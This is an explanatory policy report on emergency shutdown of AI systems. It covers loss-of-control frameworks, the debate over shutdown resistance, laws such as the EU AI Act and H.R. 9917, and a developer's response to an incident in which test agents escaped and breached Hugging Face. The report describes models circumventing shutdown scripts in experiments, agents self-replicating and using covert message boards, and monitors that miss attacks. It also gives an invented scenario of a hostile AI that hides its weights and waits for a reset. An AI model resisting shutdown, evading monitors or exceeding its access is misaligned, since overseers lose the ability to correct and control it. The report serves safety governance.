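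*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But some defences against tampering with a model also protect it from being copied, so a developer cannot easily follow this advice and keep its weights safe.

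### Accident or adversary?

If the danger comes from the AI itself, the right response depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, and only work done beforehand is useful. Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones.

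In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. It may adapt to each countermeasure, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each with authorisation from a higher level, which stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. An accidental loss of control comes from systems that act too fast or depend on each other too closely. No system is resisting, and separating them ends the problem, so operators need a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that they install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use one to halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors have emergency systems that shut them down when a reading passes a safe limit.

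The wrong response could make things worse. An automatic breaker that resets after an hour might suit a runaway trading program, but a hostile system could wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the authorities relax. Escalation could be too slow in an accident, because officials may still be seeking authorisation when the damage is complete.

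Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents by how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure. A highly capable system that has just escaped but still depends on computers the authorities can identify is in a "self-exfiltration window". This is the best time to stop it, and it may be short. A swarm of less capable agents can be harder to remove if it has already spread across cloud services and household devices. In "slow capture", which is accidental, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems for years until they can no longer manage without them. This may never set off an alarm, so it is unlikely to trigger an emergency shutdown.

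The scheme's weak point is that someone has to know which type of incident they are facing. Gruetzemacher describes "emergent autonomous dynamics", in which entrenched systems seem to act like an adversary without any intent, but leaves detection and verification out of the framework. In the first hour, operators may have to respond before they can tell an accident from an attack. A breaker that stays open until a person resets it would be a reasonable compromise, since it acts quickly and does not automatically give a hostile system a second chance.

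### How much control has been lost?

Gruetzemacher's definition covers only extreme cases. Stix and colleagues use a wider scale with three degrees.

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

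Stix and colleagues put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The deleted database would be a Deviation, and the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim contained, probably would be too.

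To build the scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, which is too high for any of the 12 to count as a Deviation, and four of the scenarios end in extinction. The literature therefore mostly covers disasters far larger than anything in the 2026 record, with the least coverage of the small incidents that operators are most likely to face first.

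The scale rates harm by severity and persistence, where persistence means how hard the harm is to interrupt. But Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both, so an expensive event automatically counts as persistent. This is a flaw because a single command can destroy billions of dollars' worth of data and then stop, while a problem that causes little financial damage can recur for months. Someone deciding whether to shut down a model needs to distinguish these cases.

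### An illustration: from the first alert to the order

The following scenario is invented. It is an illustration of how an alert might become an order, not a forecast.

| Time | What happens | How people could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:10 | An agent that tidies up a retailer's cloud accounts finds an old password and uses it to rent extra servers. A spending monitor sends an alert. | The extra cost looks like normal growth. |
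| 08:30 | An engineer reads the alert, cancels the password and closes the servers she can see. | She assumes that a human thief used the password and tells nobody outside the company. |
| 13:00 | The cloud company finds the same pattern at three other customers. | Each complaint goes to a different support team. |
| 16:00 | The developer learns that its model is behind all four cases and tries to reproduce the behaviour. | The model behaves well in the test, so the developer blames the customers' settings. |
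| 20:00 | Logs show that the agents have started copies of their own programs on the rented servers. | Managers cannot agree whether this is an emergency and leave it until morning. |
| 23:30 | The developer phones the government. | The duty officer does not know which agency should take the call. |
| Tuesday, 03:00 | The government orders the developer to stop serving the model. | The order reaches the developer but not another company that also serves the model. |

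Nearly 25 hours pass between the alert and the order, even though nobody misses anything. Somani and colleagues warn of two of the weak points: models may act differently under test, and there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The others are ordinary office mistakes that can happen without the AI deceiving anyone.

The order works in this case because the agents still need the developer's model and can do little once it stops responding. If they had copied the model's weights on Monday, the order would have come too late. A spending limit that automatically cut the agent off at 02:10 would have limited the disruption to one retailer.

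### Would a dangerous system be hard to stop?

Sceptics question whether AI would resist a critical shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down on request, and will not try to block the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that the usual arguments for this claim need much stronger assumptions or evidence, though he does not claim to have shown that designing such an agent is easy.

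The best-known argument is that an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and that a catastrophe would undermine many of them. An agent that wants to finish a task may therefore not be willing to cause a catastrophe to do so.

In experiments, some models have shown a kind of resistance to shutdown. In a study discussed by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure fell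 to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad thinks we can learn little about catastrophes from this. Nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down, which suggests the resistance came at least partly from confusion about the instructions. Still, an operator in an emergency may not have time to try several wordings, and one resistant model in wide use would be enough to cause trouble.

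Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its off button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad objects that a human request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes will care about whether it ignores them.

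Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a situation that did not occur in its training. The agent may have learned a reward function (a score for each outcome) that makes shutting down the best choice. Swapping the score for shutdown with the score for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a second function, under which shutting down is not best if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Both functions fit the training equally well. If they are also equally likely, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one half, and it falls with each additional state of this kind. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models generalise from familiar cases to new ones. A model that has learned to comply with shutdown requests in training will probably comply in a new setting too.

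Overestimating the problem could also do harm. One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between running for a short time and a long one. Thorstad shows that in a simple coin-collecting game, such an agent gives up coins it could have collected by playing longer, and that adding coins to the longer game can make this loss arbitrarily large.

There is also a broader doubt about how likely a catastrophe is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the danger seriously but insist that each step towards extinction needs its own evidence. A failure has to cause real harm, the harm has to spread, attempts to intervene have to fail, and then recovery has to fail. Evidence that a model resists shutdown in a maths test is relevant to only one of those steps.

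A shutdown can be difficult even if the AI never resists, which is the strongest answer to the sceptics. Thorstad's argument is about what an agent would do when someone asks it to stop, so it does not help if nobody has noticed the problem, if copies are running on computers nobody can find, or if a hospital cannot manage without the system. Stix and colleagues add that even perfectly aligned systems, whose goals match those of their developers, could suffer "pure malfunctions". They also consider it highly likely that society will at some point face a loss-of-control threat, but they base this on a theoretical model and give no probability for any particular scenario.

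Thorstad argues persuasively that today's experiments don't prove future systems will try to preserve themselves. But that argument gives much less reason to neglect emergency shutdowns, since neither the withdrawal of Fable 5 nor the intrusion at Hugging Face required an AI that refused to be turned off.

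## Who has the legal power to order one?

Neither the withdrawal of Fable 5 nor the end of the intrusion at Hugging Face resulted from a law written for AI. Perez surveyed forty laws, agreements, standards and company policies on AI for provisions on stopping it. Only seven contain a binding requirement, and none of those sets out a full procedure for carrying out a stop and later lifting it.

### Seven out of forty

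The survey covers national, regional and international rules written mainly to govern AI, along with technical standards and the policies of large developers. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only forbid a certain kind of output, such as deepfakes. Perez counted provisions that let a public authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require developers to build in the means, but not provisions for suspending a single user.

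The other thirty-three either do not address halting or have no legal force on it. American state laws mostly require companies to assess risks, disclose information and report incidents. The OECD's AI principles and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology mention a capacity to halt, but nobody has to follow them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise in their safety policies to delay or withhold a model in certain circumstances. Perez finds nothing in the three policies about halting a model that is already running.

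| Law | What triggers a stop | Who acts or gives the order | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a breach of the rules | The company using the system, its provider, national authorities or the European Commission | Use of a high-risk system, or the availability of a system or model in the EU |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (provision from 2020) | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | The technology and the services that use it |
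| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The Minister of Science and ICT | The breach, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | A serious incident | Developers, providers or state agencies | The system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or a provider's refusal to correct a violation | The provider, then regulators | The content, then the service |
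| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a violation | The provider, then regulators | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | A licensee disables the label that marks output as AI-made | The provider, within 96 hours | That licensee's use of the system |

Seven is a generous count, because California's law is about labelling and the system keeps running for every other customer. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. But the survey leaves out general law, which can be powerful, as the worldwide withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. The count therefore measures how far lawmakers have planned for stopping AI, and governments can go further by using general law.

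The gaps are mostly practical. None of the laws covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, which are three of the six places where someone could halt a running agent. No law requires the firms behind a single agent to cooperate in stopping it. The EU act specifies who must notify whom but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. None of the forty documents sets out the order of steps for a stop, or who may authorise a return to service and on what evidence.

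### Europe, Korea and China

Of the authorities surveyed, only the European Commission has binding power over a general-purpose model itself, rather than over a product built on one. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power applies to the European market, so an American developer could probably comply by disconnecting its European customers. That would not stop an agent run from Texas from attacking a computer in Paris.

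The Act separately requires a "stop" button for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place. The provider must design the system so that a human overseer can bring it to a halt "in a safe state", a term the Act doesn't define. The overseer works for the company that uses the system, and no public authority can use the button. That company must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions could create a risk, but it relies on the provider for much of the information it would need to judge this. National authorities can order a system off the market, but they can give the operator up to 15 working days to comply, which is far too long for an emergency. Perez counts enacted law, including some provisions that are not yet in force.

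South Korea has a power much closer to an emergency shutdown. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate a shutdown function to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the Minister of Science and ICT can only recommend that companies build such a function, so an agency might ask a company to activate one it never installed. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated institution behind it, would work in a real emergency. The newer Korean act adds no such power, though it funds research into implementing the old one.

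China puts more weight on planning by companies. Its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require providers to have an emergency response plan. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other binding rule on what to preserve during a stop. Non-binding guidelines from May 2026 also recommend that AI service providers set up emergency intervention mechanisms. Regulators can order a service to stop if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Perez thinks the Chinese rules are designed to control information. Regulators can use them to close a chatbot that spreads illegal content, but the rules don't cover an agent whose actions continue after the service closes.

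### What the US government can do now

No American law written for AI lets an official halt a system that is running. The June directive remains unpublished, and as Perez notes, the government has not stated its exact legal basis. Anthropic says only that the government cited national security authorities, so outsiders can hardly judge whether the directive was lawful. Anthropic disputed the evidence and also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who wants the government to have a shutdown power, also criticized the method, complaining in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

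Export law is poorly suited to ordering a shutdown because it governs who may receive a technology. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a company that could might have obeyed the June order and kept serving Americans. Export controls also seem hard to apply to a purely domestic danger, such as an agent that a US company runs on its own servers for American customers. A foreigner who uses a hosted model never receives its weights, so it is debatable whether any controlled technology has been transferred.

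Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed about a week before the directive, did not fill the gap. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days. It assigns AI security tasks to five officials, none of them the Commerce Secretary, and names no leader. Its firmest provision, which directs prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers, applies only after an attack.

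The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6. OpenAI had signed one with the government's AI testing body in August 2024, and by May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had similar arrangements. These agreements work only while the company prefers to cooperate. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halting a system.

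States have even less power to shut down a model. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but the officials who receive the reports cannot order the developer to shut the model down. Oregon is using its position as a customer instead. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, the governor ordered new safeguards for AI that the state buys, including consideration of a "kill switch" for certain systems.

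### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would be the first American law to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current US cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that operate such a system or a product that incorporates it, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

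A new company with a dangerous model but few sales would not be covered, because its revenue would fall below the threshold. A developer that only publishes weights for download might also not be covered, because it is not clearly running a service. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule every year, so the government could close these gaps without new legislation.

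Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of learning about it. The bill defines four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
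- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill's definition of loss of control requires harm only when the conduct is unintended, so an agent that disregarded an instruction in a hospital could qualify even if a nurse stopped it a minute later. The definition is much looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only extreme cases.

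Once the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, the bill lets the Secretary order any proportionate action, from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance themselves and report to Congress.

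The 15-day deadline is long for a law about emergencies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for an ordinary report. Both New York and California require a company to alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A Secretary who relied on the federal report might not know for two weeks that there was anything to stop.

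A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in both cases after notice and a hearing. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the higher penalty would be roughly 11 per cent of that. If an order threatened most of a company's sales, paying the penalty could be cheaper than obeying. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which may be the stronger threat.

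### Would it have covered the cases of 2026?

As written, the bill might have covered neither the Fable 5 affair nor the Hugging Face breach, although its sponsors say it addresses the problems behind both. A jailbreak doesn't count as an incident just because it exposes a dangerous capability. Amazon's researchers also found their jailbreak while testing the model, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour in a controlled environment. The exclusion is reasonable because testers might look less hard for problems if each one they found could lead to a shutdown order.

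The Hugging Face breach shows the weakness of this rule. It began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill targets systems that companies offer to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The government could argue that the exclusion for testing no longer applied, because the agents had left the controlled environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. It could also argue that the agent combined the unreleased model with OpenAI's GPT, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. But a company could dispute both points while the attack continued. The Secretary could not remove the exclusion by rule, because the power to update definitions does not extend to incidents.

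### Where the bill stands

Mark (2026), in *AI kill switch bill is dead*, reported in September that Senator Rand Paul had blocked a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, from quickly passing a kill-switch requirement. The House bill, H.R. 9917, was still pending in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and a member must reintroduce it.

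Its prospects may be better next year. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, will co-chair a new AI safety caucus. Brett Guthrie, another Republican, said at the same October event as Lieu that developers should have a kill switch, although he opposes slowing development down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports incoming Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government.

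California's legislature passed an earlier shutdown bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly and to state in advance under what conditions they would do so. In some circumstances, the duty would also have applied to operators of computing clusters, which H.R. 9917 does not cover. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under a similar clause in the federal bill, the Secretary would make that assessment.

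Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety review exists, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' "pause" would apply to every developer above the threshold without needing an incident to trigger it, so it is closer to a halt than to an emergency shutdown. The Senate and House versions are both in committee.

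### Who should hold the switch?

Anthropic, the administration and the sponsors of H.R. 9917 all accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model, but they disagree about who should decide and under what rules.

The developer can act fastest and usually knows the model best, but it also has the most to lose from stopping. Perez sees this as the central difficulty, because the company that designs the tests and interprets the results has a financial interest in keeping the system running. Anthropic also acknowledges in its safety policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment while being good at hiding evidence. If only the company can order a shutdown, it might base its decision on a reassuring report that the dangerous model helped write.

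A regulator does not depend on the model's sales, and could build expertise as aviation authorities have. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in 2019, it could draw on an established system for collecting and checking safety data. AI regulators have barely begun to build such a system, and they would also depend on companies to carry out their orders. Perez does not consider this dependence a fatal weakness, because a regulator can have the authority to order a stop while a company has the technical means to perform it, provided that the law requires the company to keep those means ready.

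A president can overrule hesitant agencies, which is useful when minutes count but also makes political abuse easier. Because Trump's administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic and kept its reasons for the June directive secret, the public could not tell whether the directive was a genuine precaution or retaliation. A president could also spare a friendly company whose model was more dangerous. H.R. 9917 would give the decision to a department with written rules, but the president can fire the Secretary at will, and the bill's definition of loss of control is loose enough to allow many pretexts.

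Courts are more independent, and a judge can hear the company before ruling. Courts were responsible for 41 of the 241 stops of harmful AI in Perez's study of recorded incidents. But Perez doubts that courts or agencies can assemble a case in time when a catastrophe unfolds very quickly. A court is better placed to review an order soon after it takes effect than to approve it in advance.

The most convincing arrangement would let the developer stop its own system at once, a specialist regulator order a stop if the developer won't, and a court lift that order. Perez warns that each additional person with authority is another person an attacker could impersonate. A company would therefore need to be able to verify an order without relying on the AI system it is about to stop.

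### Safeguards against a bad order

H.R. 9917 does not specify how strong the evidence must be before the Secretary can determine that an incident has occurred. It requires an explanation to Congress but not to the company. Perez would let the supervising agency act earlier, when a stop is necessary to avert serious and imminent harm, and would extend its power to cloud providers and others who control the infrastructure. But the order would have to state its reasons, identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users. This seems better than the bill's approach, which makes the government wait until an incident has happened and then places few requirements on it.

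Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, so a ruling could easily come after the emergency was over.

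The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it, so a regulator could leave a model offline indefinitely without justifying the decision again. Perez proposes that every order expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. Each order would also state from the start what the company must do to resume and who can certify that it has done so. The expiry date matters most as a protection against abuse, because it makes officials repeatedly defend the order instead of leaving the company to challenge it.

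Neither the bill nor Perez's list of safeguards for emergency orders provides compensation, although Perez argues that the law should assign liability for wrongful stops. Compensating the company and its customers would give officials a reason to be careful with an order whose costs otherwise fall entirely on others. It could also make them hesitate in a real emergency, since compensation for shutting down a widely used model might run to billions of dollars. Limiting compensation to orders that a court finds unlawful or made in bad faith would reduce that problem, because the government would not face a claim just because an official acting on reasonable evidence had overestimated the danger.

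## How would a developer stop its own systems?

A developer needs nobody's permission to stop its own systems, but it has to find every place where they are running. In July 2026 this took OpenAI ten days. The main model was for internal research only, so no customer lost a service, and the episode gives little idea of how fast a company could withdraw a public product. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) do provide a dated record of a real stop.

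| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Received a security alert about unusual account activity and began stopping the cybersecurity test behind it |
| 20 July | Removed accounts and programs that the agents had created, blocked the test from running anywhere, and found with Hugging Face that both were probably investigating the same intrusion |
| 21 July | Disclosed its involvement publicly |
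| 23 July | Reported a complete shutdown of all work using that family of research models, and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the main model, and to models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down one more checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that it had since found |

The entries for 23 and 25 July overlap, so the first report of a complete shutdown either came too early or covered less than it seemed to.

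### The alert

OpenAI's current monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers, which gives a developer a reason to leave some work unmonitored.

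In July the monitors were not running on the tests from which the agents escaped. OpenAI claims its present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, and recognising a known incident is easier than catching a new kind.

Anthropic has published figures from a harder test in a risk report on its older model Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50 per cent of malicious behaviour. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring caught 8 in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten. It therefore caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks per trial on average, so the 50 per cent figure seems to include any attack caught at least once. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new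 vulnerabilities, some of which now have patches.

Accidental misbehaviour may be easier to detect. Perez cites a study of agents that drift over a limit in small steps that look sensible. A simple monitor flagged about 95 per cent of the violations, on average almost four steps early. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a developer should probably trust its monitors more with a careless agent than with a hostile one.

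People can also raise the alarm, if someone passes their warning on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. They had the affected software store rebuilt, then restarted the tests, and the agents were back online by 8 July.

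### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's most severe alerts page its safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The most useful part of this rule is that if they are still unsure by then, they must stop the agent rather than let it keep working while they investigate.

If the alert takes 30 minutes and the check another 30, an agent could run for about an hour after the monitoring first detects it. In July the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters, so a one-hour response would have left time to intervene. The same response would be far too slow to stop an agent that was deleting a database.

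The people who check an alert may misread it. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. Even people who recognise the danger may not act on it. Perez notes that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon all of them.

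OpenAI staff who are paged can end an experiment themselves, and the company is drawing up clearer rules on who else may stop a run and who approves a restart. Top executives would presumably decide whether to withdraw a public model, and the 30-minute rule sets no deadline for that. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California changed its rules so that any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A similar right at OpenAI would have given the team that noticed the message board in May a direct way to ask for a stop.

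OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if staff did not respond to a page within a short period. Its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also told two House Democrats that it was developing automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*.

An automatic shutdown would remove the half-hour wait for a human check, but it could stop only what the monitors detect, and it would also act on their false alarms. It therefore suits tests, which engineers can run again, better than a service that people rely on. The shutdown system would also need protection from attack. In 2017 investigators found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

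### Cutting credentials and tools

It makes sense to cut an agent's access before stopping its model, because the agent's program can keep working after the model stops. OpenAI's security staff did much of this in the first hours of 20 July. They ended six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 software repositories the agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

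The agents had obtained a key that let them create new administrator credentials. Closing accounts would therefore not have been enough, so OpenAI also started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster. The agents held passwords to other companies' systems too, and only those companies could cancel them. Hugging Face had already changed two of these passwords by the time OpenAI called.

Telling an agent to stop is a poor substitute for cutting its access. Perez notes that in shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that take priority over a user's message. Other agents obey too easily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match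 the owner's. A developer therefore needs controls that the agent cannot alter and a way to check who is giving the command.

### Inference, training runs and weights

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference on frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work one job at a time. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for stronger security. OpenAI is now building a tool that will let responders halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task.

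A developer is less sure of being able to stop an agent when the agent's program belongs to a customer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes a system that can block a suspicious conversation automatically. But automatic blocking covers only some kinds of request. For others, the customer may receive an alert while the agent keeps running, and the system doesn't cover one older way of calling the models. Even a notice that OpenAI has paused a request confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block, so the customer still has to check whether the agent has stopped and what it did before then.

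Training runs are easier to stop cleanly because the software regularly saves checkpoints. If the training team saves a final checkpoint before shutting a run down, the run can resume later with almost no loss. An abrupt shutdown loses the work done since the previous checkpoint, which costs money but is rarely dangerous.

Choosing a checkpoint to restart from is harder. OpenAI found that the model behind the intrusion had learned some of its bad behavior in training, and that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common over the course of one run. The latest checkpoint from such a run may have the same problem, so the team might have to go back to an earlier one and repeat weeks of work.

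To secure the weights, a developer mainly needs to keep a good inventory. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It still found another checkpoint on 29 July, six days after the main lockdown. The model had little traffic, which may be why nobody noticed it sooner.

### Telling others and keeping the evidence

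OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had left on another company's platform, and called again. Hugging Face recognised the passwords and had seen the same outside account in its own investigation. The call between the two victims' security teams did more to identify the attacker than several days of separate work.

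That call was possible because OpenAI had saved the agents' files before removing them. It had been less careful earlier in July, when rebuilding the software store also wiped the agents' message board. Some record survived, since OpenAI could later date messages on the board back to 12 May, but responders should copy a compromised system before they clean it. When OpenAI blocks a customer's agent, it similarly advises the customer to keep the request and response identifiers, the record of tool use and their own application's records, and warns that its alerts are not a complete history.

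The developer of a public model would have more people to tell. Every cloud company that serves the model has to cut it off too, and customers need to know whether to wait or switch to an alternative. These calls should start as soon as the developer decides to shut the model down, because one slow partner could keep it running for hours. Authorities will want evidence as well as a warning, and a company may not want to hand it over. OpenAI left a log of the hack out of its reply to the House Democrats, and one of them, Greg Casar, called the omission "deeply concerning".

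### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

Perez uses examples such as escalators and industrial machinery to show that a stop has to suit the state of the system. An escalator normally slows down gradually, in what engineers call a glide stop, so that riders are not thrown forward. The emergency button stops it at once and can injure them. Standards for industrial machinery also distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to rest before cutting it.

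For an agent, that state includes its unfinished work. An agent stopped while moving customer records to a new database might have deleted the old copies before writing all the new ones. A clean stop has to take steps in the right order, as in a chemical plant. Perez points out that it must also deal with every task the agent has scheduled and every instruction it has sent. OpenAI offers its customers no general way to resume a conversation that its monitoring has stopped, so a person has to work out what the agent finished and complete or reverse the rest.

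Stopping a system can also cause harm that the system was preventing. In July 2013 a fire broke out in the locomotive of an oil train parked on a slope in Nantes, Quebec. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, but it had been supplying air to the brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. A developer could make a similar mistake by switching off a model that another company uses to detect fraud or check the actions of other agents.

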